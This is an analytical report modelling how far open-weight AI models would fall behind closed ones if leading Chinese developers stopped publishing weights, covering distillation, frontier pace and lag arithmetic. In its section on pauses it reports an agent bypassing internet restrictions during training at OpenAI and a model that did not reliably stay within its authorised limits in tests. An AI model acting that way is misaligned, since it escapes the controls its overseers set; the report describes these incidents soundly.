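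Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. In the earlier lag formula with g at 15, a twofold reduction shortens the lag by three months and a sixfold reduction by eight. Distillation may therefore explain a good part of Moonshot's unusual efficiency. In early 2026 Anthropic, a competitor, accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, but the accusation does not show how much they gained.

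Distillation needs little data compared with pre-training. DeepSeek trained its Qwen2.5 students on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the 45 trillion tokens used to pre-train Inkling. Good teacher models are scarcer than data. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to build practice tasks and pay for the compute to run them.

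Distillation is easy to count twice. MIRI deliberately includes distilled models, because followers learn from existing ones, so its factor of 16 a year already reflects distillation. Reducing a tenfold deficit to 2.5 for a fourfold saving from distillation, and then applying the 16, gives four months, which is too short. The calculation should use either the 16 alone, which gives ten months, or a yearly factor that excludes distillation, with the saving counted separately. With the fourfold saving, a factor of 6 gives about six months, and a factor of 3 gives ten.

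Even the lower rates may include some gains from distillation. Companies often do not reveal whether they distilled a model, so Ho and colleagues could exclude only the cases they knew about. Epoch AI also thinks better data, including text generated by other models, accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. It is therefore safer to assume a separate saving at the low end of the range.

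### Teachers after a stop

Thinking Machines' Inkling shows how much a remaining developer can depend on the companies that might stop. According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models at the start of Inkling's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning. Presumably, Thinking Machines could have used data from another model instead, but Inkling would have been worse or taken longer to build.

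Kimi K3.1 Pro, already public, is much stronger than K2.5, so the next Inkling could have a better teacher than the first one did even if Moonshot never published again. A student can sometimes surpass its teacher, especially with reinforcement learning, but it gains less as the gap between them shrinks, so the last Chinese releases would help the remaining developers less as they caught up. The central estimate for catching up is six months, and the remaining developers would start to run out of stronger open models to learn from just as they took over the open frontier.

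Newer Chinese models might still be available through APIs. China's draft export rules exempt API access, and a company that stopped publishing weights would have more reason to sell it. A developer elsewhere could train on the models' answers if the company's terms allowed it. This would preserve part of the saving, although the company could change its terms or withdraw access at any time.

The strongest models to learn from are American closed models, and their developers generally forbid customers to use the outputs to train competing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also share information to prevent such copying by Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. According to the same report, Anthropic decided in April 2026 to offer its Mythos model only to selected partners. It cited cybersecurity, but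 limited access also protects a model from distillation. In November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Freedom Bunker. If the companies did so, outsiders would have no outputs from those models to train on.

These restrictions make the Chinese models more important to small Western companies than their scores alone suggest. If Anthropic's accusations are right, some of Claude's abilities have reached Chinese open models, and developers such as Thinking Machines can learn from those models without access to Claude. If the releases stopped, these developers could no longer pick up new abilities this way. Nobody has measured how much ability is passed on like this. People try to guess which model learned from which by analyzing characteristic words in their outputs, but this is weak evidence.

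Google, OpenAI and Meta would lose far less than independent developers, because they can use their own closed models as teachers. A small open model from one of them could gain abilities that no outside developer can copy directly, if the company is willing to share them. The independents' future models may not all be open either. Axios reports that Thinking Machines has not promised to publish the weights of Inkling's successors.

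## How fast the closed frontier moves

Closed models have improved faster since the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace within a year. How much such a gain adds to open models' lag depends mostly on whether other developers share it.

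### The pace since 2024

Epoch AI fits one straight line to 13 reasoning models that set records on release, and another to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line for reasoning models is roughly twice as steep. An earlier Epoch analysis split the record by date and also found that the pace roughly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

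The newer line predicts a score of about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. The actual record has risen less smoothly than the line. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June and still held the record on 1 September, when the line stood at about 165. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, and Epoch scored it at 167 on a later edition of the index. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose by almost 16 points a year.

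It is unclear from these scores whether the frontier has accelerated in the past year, because the answer depends on where the period is divided. The frontier rose by 15 points a year before GPT-5 and by 16 after it. If the period is instead divided at GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months later and scored only 0.3 points higher, the rates are 13 and 18.

A second measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Epoch found that this growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, measured on a logarithmic scale. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. By then, spending on reinforcement learning would be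 a sizable share of all compute spending, so it presumably could no longer grow much faster than the total.

Time-horizon measurements cannot currently test that prediction. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks do not give reliable results above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

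Some of the latest progress is in lowering costs, which the ECI does not measure. On a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So an open model could match an older closed model's score but be much further behind on price.

### What a faster frontier does to the lag

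If open models stop improving, they fall another month behind each month, even if the closed frontier speeds up, because the date when closed models passed the best open model is already fixed. The gap in points depends on the closed frontier's speed, growing by 15 points in a year at the current pace and by 30 at twice that pace.

The result is different if open developers keep improving. Suppose capability C rises with the logarithm of effective compute E, so that C = k·ln(E) + b, and closed developers have R times as much effective compute as the remaining developers. The gap in points is then

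gap = k·ln(R)

The gap depends only on the ratio of the two sides' effective compute, so a constant ratio gives a constant gap however fast both sides grow. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the frontier rises by k·ln(g) points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives the earlier formula for the lag, ln(R)/ln(g).

At 15 points a year and 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, k is 15/ln(15), or about 5.5. A tenfold ratio in effective compute therefore gives a gap of about 13 points and a lag of ten months. If new methods that everyone can use doubled the pace to 30 points a year, the gap would still be 13 points, but the lag would be only five months. Effective compute would then have to grow 225-fold a year (15 times 15), because points rise with its logarithm. At 6 points a year, the pace of the non-reasoning models, the same gap would mean a lag of more than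 two years.

A smaller gap in points can be a longer gap in months. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it was 3 points below the best closed model on Epoch's current scores, but 14 months behind. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was more than 7 points below, but only five months behind.

The logarithmic relation is an assumption. The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that a tenfold ratio corresponds to about 10 points and eight months, somewhat less than in this example.

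Epoch's September scores also provide a check on the remaining developers, some of whose models previously had only converted scores. Inkling scores 148.7, close to its converted value, but Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 143.1, about four points below its converted value. With that score, the lag after stop B in mid-June would have been over 14 months, slightly above the earlier range. Inkling Small then scored 150.2 in July, 12 points and nine to ten months behind the closed frontier. This supports a starting lag of about ten months on public scores.

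A change of pace affects the gap in points immediately, but its full effect on the lag in months takes longer to appear. The table shows hypothetical cases in which the open frontier starts ten months and 12.5 points behind, and both frontiers have been gaining 15 points a year.

| What changes | Gap after one year | Lag after one year | Gap after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
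| Nothing | 12.5 points | 10 months | 12.5 points | 10 months |
| Both sides double their pace | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Both sides halve their pace | 12.5 | 16 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Only the closed side doubles its pace | 27.5 | 11 | 42.5 | 17 |
| The open side stalls | 27.5 | 22 | 42.5 | 34 |
| The open side stalls and the closed side doubles its pace | 42.5 | 22 | 72.5 | 34 |
| The closed side pauses for three months, then resumes | 8.75 | 7 | 8.75 | 7 |

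When only closed developers speed up, the lag hardly changes in the first year, even though the gap in points more than doubles. For the first ten months, open developers are still reaching scores that closed models passed before the speedup. After that, the lag grows by half a month each month.

### Gains that stay inside the closed laboratories

The best evidence of a faster pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's compute and staffing data and its benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

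METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, then without that assistance it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

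Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate depends heavily on METR's choices. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. 1.4 is probably the better guide to the lag of open models, because the closed frontier consists of the best models from any company. It is also close to the acceleration in Epoch's public scores if the period is divided at GPT-5 Pro.

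The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025, its basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's own estimates have been lower. It estimated an acceleration of 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card, according to Infobae. METR explains that its estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The case for a doubling therefore depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test.

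Sources disagree about what this means for Anthropic's safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this after METR's review.

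Individual productivity is a weaker guide to pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling output would not necessarily double progress, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the productivity gains were noticeable but probably too small to speed up progress much.

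OpenAI has given less direct evidence. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was the company's first public model with that rating. But the rating doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI now works.

If closed developers work *a* times as fast as before and everyone else keeps the old pace, the lag eventually grows by 1 − 1/*a* months each month. That is six months a year if *a* is 2, about three and a half months if it is 1.4, and about one month if it is 1.1. If the acceleration began in October 2025, it would not start to affect a ten-month lag until August 2026, so it would not show in the counts from earlier that year.

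At least some of the causes of the acceleration appear to be private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes could give others "a roadmap".

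Other gains are easier to share, because anyone can rent a released model through an API. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and the remaining developers can use slightly older assistants in much the same way. If the closed developers doubled their pace and the remaining developers sped up by half, a ten-month lag would first fall to just under seven months, then grow by a quarter of a month each month, returning to ten months 20 months after the speedup began. A partly shared speedup can therefore keep the lag below its starting level for more than a year, even though the closed developers are moving faster.

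So far, the remaining developers have improved slightly more slowly than the closed frontier. Their best ECI score rose from 140.7 (gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) to 150.2 (Inkling Small, July 2026), or about ten points a year. Two models are limited evidence, but they do not suggest that the remaining developers already share the full benefit.

### Pauses and withheld models

Safety concerns slowed the closed developers several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments.

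In September, an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training at OpenAI. The company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

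Pauses this short have little effect. Even if the whole closed frontier had stopped for two weeks, it would have lost about 0.6 points at the current pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the months of these pauses and is still about twice the old pace.

A longer pause by closed developers would immediately narrow the gap in points, as long as open developers kept working. It would shorten the lag only once open models reached the scores that closed models had reached late because of the pause. If open developers were ten months behind, a pause in August 2026 would begin to shorten the lag around June 2027. If open models had stopped improving, the pause would not shorten the lag at all.

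A slowdown by all developers would lengthen the lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for all frontier laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the remaining developers joined and everyone's pace halved, open models would still trail closed ones by 13 points, but the lag would eventually double to 20 months.

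Shelving a finished model holds back the public frontier, but unlike pausing training, it can still leave the developer with the capability internally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public probably waited only a month or so longer for a new Astra model. If a company withheld its best models for years, open models would seem to catch up on public indices even if the true lag had not changed.

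Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how far ahead the internal frontier is. METR saw results for three recent unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. According to thezvi, a variant of Model 3 became Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on 9 November. The public therefore got this model between six weeks and three months after training ended, when Anthropic had already finished training Model 4.

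If developers hold back other closed models for about as long, the true lag would be six weeks to three months longer than the public one. The gap would be two to four points wider at the current pace, and about twice that if the internal pace has doubled. This is a rough estimate from one model at one company. It is consistent with the earlier finding that Claude Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's lag, because the other models that had passed K3 were presumably also finished some time before release.

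Because access is restricted, public scores are most likely to understate the closed frontier in biology and hacking, where a downloadable model without safeguards would also worry governments most. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is available to everyone. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on the earlier Fable 5, the model handed about 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

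## Combining the inputs: a lag of months or of years

After a stop, people who want downloadable models could choose between the last ones that the leading releasers published and whatever the remaining developers publish next. The lag at any date is that of the better option. It depends on the lag on the day of the stop with the leading releasers included (L₀) and without them (L₁), the number of months since then (t), and the remaining developers' rate of progress divided by the closed frontier's (r).

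### The path of the lag

The last released model matches closed models from L₀ months before the stop. Its weights don't change, so t months after the stop it trails by L₀ + t months.

The remaining developers start at the level that closed models had reached L₁ months before the stop. Each month they cover r months of the closed frontier's past progress, while the present also moves on by a month. Their lag therefore changes by 1 − r each month, and after t months it is L₁ + (1 − r)t. The lag of the open frontier is the smaller of the two:

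lag = min(L₀ + t, L₁ + (1 − r)t)

It rises by one month per month until the remaining developers pass the last released model, which happens at

t = (L₁ − L₀)/r

From then on the lag stays at L₁ if r is 1 and grows by 1 − r months each month if r is below 1.

Growth rates give a rough value for r. On the same logarithmic assumption as before, r = ln(h)/ln(g), where h is the yearly growth factor of the remaining developers' effective compute and g is the closed frontier's. With threefold yearly gains from algorithms for everyone and fivefold growth in closed developers' compute, g is again 15. If the remaining developers' compute grows threefold, h is 9 and r is about 0.8. If it doesn't grow at all, h is 3 and r is about 0.4.

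This example uses L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 14. L₁ is close to the lag that stop B would have left on Epoch's index in June 2026, before Thinking Machines released Inkling.

| Remaining developers | They pass the last released model after | Lag after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace (r = 1) | 10 months | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Compute grows threefold a year (r = 0.8) | 12.5 months | 16 | 19 | 21 |
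| Compute is flat (r = 0.4) | 25 months | 16 | 28 | 36 |
| Nobody is left | never | 16 | 28 | 40 |

After one year the lag is between 14 and 16 months on every path, but after three years it could be anywhere from 14 to 40 months. Until the remaining developers pass the last released model, the open frontier's lag does not show how fast they are progressing. Measuring their progress sooner would require tracking their own models, which after a year would trail by 14, 16 or 21 months on the first three paths.

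### Inputs for a stop at the end of 2026

The starting point changed on 1 December, when Amazon released its first large open-weight model, Ergo. Two days later, Raschka placed Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. On that scale, L₁ is just under six months and stop B would add less than three months, about half the extra lag that seemed typical for 2026.

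One index's result from two days after a launch is weak evidence for such a large revision. Inkling's lag was seven months on Artificial Analysis' index and about twelve on Epoch's, and Ergo, which is also built for coding and agent work, may well show a similar difference. For a stop at the end of 2026, the estimated extra lag is therefore three to nine months in stop B, with a central value of four, and zero to three months in stop A. In stop C, large models from Amazon and Nvidia disappear too, and the best open models come from start-ups, as they did in July, when the extra lag was around six months.

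The evidence on r is mixed. On Epoch's index, the best remaining model was 7.6 months behind in August 2025 and nine to ten months behind in July 2026. If the lag grows by about two months a year, r is a little over 0.8. Measured in points, r is lower, at about two thirds, because the remaining developers gained about ten points in that year and the closed frontier gained 15. The estimate based on lag is higher because it compares the remaining developers with the closed frontier's progress in 2025, which they were then repeating, while the estimate based on points compares them with its faster progress since, which they have yet to repeat. On Artificial Analysis' two indices, the lag at release fell from seven months with Inkling to under six with Ergo, so r was above 1 over the four and a half months between them.

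For stop B, a reasonable central value for r is 0.8, with a range from 0.65 to 1. The upper end requires at least one large company to keep publishing and increase its compute as fast as the closed laboratories do. Start-ups alone would probably increase theirs more slowly. Inkling's final run implied compute growth of 2.4 times a year, which gives an r of about 0.7. For stop A, r should be close to 1, since the other Chinese developers have kept up with Moonshot and Z.ai for two years.

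Nobody seems to have published an estimate for this exact scenario, although a question on a forecasting site may exist. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital comes closest in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives no figure but says that if China stopped releasing its strongest models, existing products "will not break. They will fall behind." State of AI predicts that a major laboratory will release or promise an open-weight model at or near the frontier, but this concerns only whether the lost releases would be replaced. The results below are arithmetic on the inputs, not anyone's forecast.

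Each cell gives a favourable, a central and an unfavourable value, in that order. The lags are in months.

| Stop | L₀ | L₁ − L₀ | r | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the best one or two stop | 4 / 6 / 8 | 0 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 0.8 | 4 / 8 / 13 | 4 / 8 / 18 |
| B: all leading Chinese developers stop | 4 / 6 / 8 | 3 / 4 / 9 | 1 / 0.8 / 0.65 | 7 / 12 / 20 | 7 / 17 / 30 |
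| C: large Western models disappear too | 4 / 6 / 8 | 4 / 6 / 11 | 0.9 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 9 / 16 / 20 | 12 / 23 / 41 |
| Nobody publishes | 4 / 6 / 8 | – | – | 16 / 18 / 20 | 40 / 42 / 44 |

The lowest and highest estimates assume the best or the worst value for every input, so each is less likely than any one of its inputs. In the central case of stop B, the remaining developers' models become the best open-weight models after five months, and the lag passes one year about a year after the stop. Three years after the stop, the lag is about a year and a half.

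### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the central case of stop B shows how much each contributes.

| What changes | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 17 |
| L₀ is 4 or 8, extra lag unchanged | 10 or 14 | 15 or 19 |
| The extra lag, L₁ − L₀, is 3 or 9 | 11 or 17 | 16 or 22 |
| r is 1 or 0.65 | 10 or 14 | 10 or 23 |
| The remaining developers' compute stops growing (r = 0.4) | 17 | 32 |
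| Closed developers speed up 1.4-fold or twofold at the stop and keep the gains private | 12 | 23 or 27 |

In the first year the starting position matters most, and it can shift by several months depending on who has released a model recently. After about 17 months, the plausible range of r affects the result more than the plausible range of the extra lag. Uncertainty about L₀ accounts for most of the public argument over how far behind open models are, but it moves the result by only two months either way.

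For the lag to reach two years within three years of stop B, r would have to fall to about 0.6. If algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, the remaining developers' compute would have to grow less than about 1.7-fold a year. AI chip sales have recently grown faster than that, so for slow compute growth alone to lower r this far, a developer's share of those sales would have to shrink every year.

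A private speedup at the closed laboratories would also lengthen the lag. If it begins on the day of the stop, as in the table, it doesn't affect the lag until the remaining developers reach that day's scores, a little over a year later. A speedup of about 1.6 times is then enough to bring the lag to two years by the end of the third year. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic, or 1.4 times when it included other laboratories' models, so the threshold lies between the two estimates.

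The effect of losing open teacher models is harder to include in the table because nobody knows how much of the remaining developers' efficiency comes from Chinese models. The earlier estimates of what distillation saves imply that losing all of those savings would eventually add three to eight months to the lag. The central result after three years would then be 20 to 25 months, if no other models replaced them as teachers.

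The total lag also differs from the lag that the stop adds. If the leading releasers would otherwise have held the lag at six months, stop B adds eleven months by the third year. But they may soon slow down even without a stop. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and operators who already do so may need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its access to overseas computing power. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late.

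Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If a developer is two months behind at each release and publishes every six months, its lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. If it publishes once a year, the lag ranges from two to fourteen months and averages eight, unless competitors fill the gaps. If the Chinese developers also slip to an r of 0.8, then without any stop the lag would reach 13 months after three years, and stop B would add only four months.

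The effect would vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. So the rule could also narrow the gaps between Chinese companies, which would make the loss of the current Chinese leader matter less.

### The case for months

Most people who expect open models to stay close were writing about the current situation, in which Chinese companies still release their models. Their arguments would only partly apply if the leading releasers stopped.

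The first is the record of past lags. Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag, three months and later four, come from periods when closed laboratories vastly outspent everyone else. Epoch also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than fourteen. Developers with far less compute thus stayed within about a year of the frontier while it moved quickly. The weakness of this evidence is that these are mostly the developers whose departure is in question.

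Nathan Lambert's "perpetual catch-up" describes a lag of months, though the phrase suggests a longer one. He argues that closed models keep opening up valuable new tasks, so open models never catch up. In February he expected a steady lag of six to nine months, which corresponds to r = 1 in the path equation. By July, after Kimi K3, he had shortened his estimate in Interconnects to perhaps three to five months.

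He also argues that followers can keep pace cheaply because American laboratories spend heavily on finding the next big step, while Chinese ones concentrate on catching up, which costs less. American start-ups would have the same advantage if they were the ones following. Lambert also doubts that money predicts how well a laboratory will do, noting that Google and Meta have the largest cash flows in business history but had fallen behind Moonshot in his July ranking.

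If followers do gain efficiency faster than leaders, the result changes considerably. Suppose the remaining developers' algorithms improve sixfold a year because they are copying, while the closed frontier's improve threefold. If their compute also grows 2.4-fold a year, their effective compute grows about 14-fold, compared with 15-fold at the frontier, and r is almost 1. However, the sixfold figure is a published estimate for leading models in general, and nobody has measured the two groups separately.

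Some of the ideas that followers need don't come from the leading releasers. Kimi K3 uses a form of attention descended from Gated Delta Networks, which came largely out of academic research in late 2024. Interconnects reports that by mid-2026 the newest Qwen models used related designs, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models were also hybrids of this general kind. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture, together with better data and training recipes, made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Other developers can read about the architecture, but they would have to work out much of the data and training recipes themselves.

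Ergo is the strongest piece of evidence for quick replacement. Amazon had not published a model of this class before, and Ergo scored about level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the Progress Index. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that, by Amazon's own measurement, Ergo's base model predicts unseen code slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Amazon also estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient on such code as the base model of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. That is a gain of about eightfold a year over 17 months, near the top of the range that seemed plausible for the remaining developers. The estimate covers only code, and Amazon chose the test.

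Amazon also has a commercial reason to continue, because it can rent out the computers that run the model. It offers Ergo through its cloud service on its own Trainium chips. A first release can't show whether that reason is strong enough for Amazon to pay for a new generation every few months.

### The case for years

Nobody cited here predicts a lag of several years after a stop. The argument for such a lag is that r would fall well below 1 for several separate reasons, the best developed of which is about compute.

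Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because many efficiency gains that help a follower also help the leaders. The leaders can also outbid their rivals for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The remaining American independents recruit in the same labour market as OpenAI and Anthropic, so being outbid may hurt them more than it hurts DeepSeek.

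However, this argument implies a lag of years only if the compute ratio keeps growing. At the growth rates assumed for stop B, the ratio grows slowly enough to add about two and a half months to the lag each year. Epoch also says that the future gap depends heavily on which laboratories choose to be open, which is a reason not to read its essay as a forecast about open models.

Sequoia Capital makes the argument about lost teachers most explicitly. Western developers are barred from learning directly from American closed models, but they can learn from them indirectly through Chinese open models, and a stop would end that indirect access.

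Sequoia proposes that frontier laboratories sell training rights to Western and allied companies, after a delay and without the most dangerous biological and hacking abilities. That could replace the lost teacher models almost entirely. As an investor, Sequoia would profit from cheaper models for the companies it funds, but its proposal also shows that part of the lag after a stop would depend on contract terms.

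Lambert thinks post-training now depends more on a model's own trial and error than on copying a smarter model, and by July he thought that unauthorised copying had contributed little to Kimi K3. If he is right, losing open teachers would do less harm than Sequoia fears. But trial and error takes a lot of compute, so the same shift strengthens the compute argument.

It also increases the value of having real users. Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, which relays a later analysis by Lambert, describes how closed laboratories can continuously improve their coding agents by learning from how customers use them. The developer of a downloadable model sees little of this usage, because the model runs on other people's machines, and earns less money to put into the next model. Weijin Research expects the difference to build up over months and to affect reliability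 on long tasks before it appears on benchmarks. However, it also expects American open models to regain ground from around 2027, and nothing in its account suggests a lag of years.

Private acceleration could weaken the case for a lag of months more than any other argument, because the historical record barely reflects it. On Epoch's index, the best remaining model in July 2026 had reached the closed frontier of about October 2025, which is when METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic begins. The r of 0.8 from that comparison therefore includes almost none of the speedup. If the speedup is real, started then and stays private, it will affect the remaining developers at once rather than a year after a stop. In the central case of stop B, the lag after three years would then be 25 months with a 1.4-fold speedup and 32 months with a twofold one.

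Ergo also fits poorly with that argument, because it matched a closed model from June 2026, well into the supposed speedup. Either Amazon shares in the gains, or coding benchmarks make Ergo look better than it is, or the general acceleration is smaller than METR's figure for Anthropic. A score for Ergo on Epoch's index would help distinguish between these explanations.

Present evidence better supports a lag of months than of years for the first two years after stop B, and for longer after stop A. The lag would reach two years or more by the third year only if there were a sustained private speedup or the large Western publishers also withdrew. Both are possible, and neither would show up in today's measurements of the lag.

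### Weak points of the equation

The equation treats L₁ as a property of the remaining developers, but it depends largely on what a few companies choose to release. Amazon led these developers on 1 December, though nobody would have counted it among them the day before. Another large company could lower L₁ again just as suddenly, or it could publish a much weaker model. In Amazon's (2026) tests on private tasks from its own businesses, an open version of Meta's Muse Spark scored 28.1, compared with 65.4 for Ergo and 85.3 for the closed Claude Opus 5.5.

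The leading releasers decide for themselves, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship, so a real stop might be gradual. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads October's draft export rules as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. If companies left one by one over two years, the stop would have no clear date, and the open frontier would move gradually from stop A towards stop B.

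Another simplification makes the results too pessimistic. The line L₀ + t assumes that nobody improves the last released models, but anyone with enough compute can keep training them. Reasoning began as an addition to existing base models, and developers could probably add the next such method to Kimi K3.1 Pro in much the same way. Many people would try. According to figures cited by Sequoia Capital, 69% of new adaptations of open models were built on Qwen by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. With such improvements, the lag would grow by less than a month per month, at least until the old base models limited further progress.

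A single lag also averages over very different abilities. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 in Amazon's tests, above both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would make its lag roughly zero. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work, it scored 21.3 against Astra's 67.9. Even there the lag may not be long. The previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored below 10, so the 47-point gap could have opened in half a year.

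Ergo also works only with text. If it became the best open model after stop B, it would not help people who need a model that understands images. For them, the open frontier would still be the last Kimi or an older model from another remaining developer, and the lag would be longer than the index shows. The path equation can be applied to each ability separately, but most abilities have too few test results to estimate L₁, let alone r.

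An index can substantially understate the gap between models. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved its index to mostly private tests in late October. No model had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the new index's coding tests but scored 37% on a set of expert-level exam questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

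The same week provided a small natural test of stop A. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet published its weights, so the best downloadable models were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 32 points each. They were 26 points behind the leader. When Moonshot uploaded its weights on 4 November, the gap fell to 12 points. On the Progress Index, the same release shortened the lag by at most three months. The rebuilt index is probably closer to what people who use models for hard professional tasks would notice.

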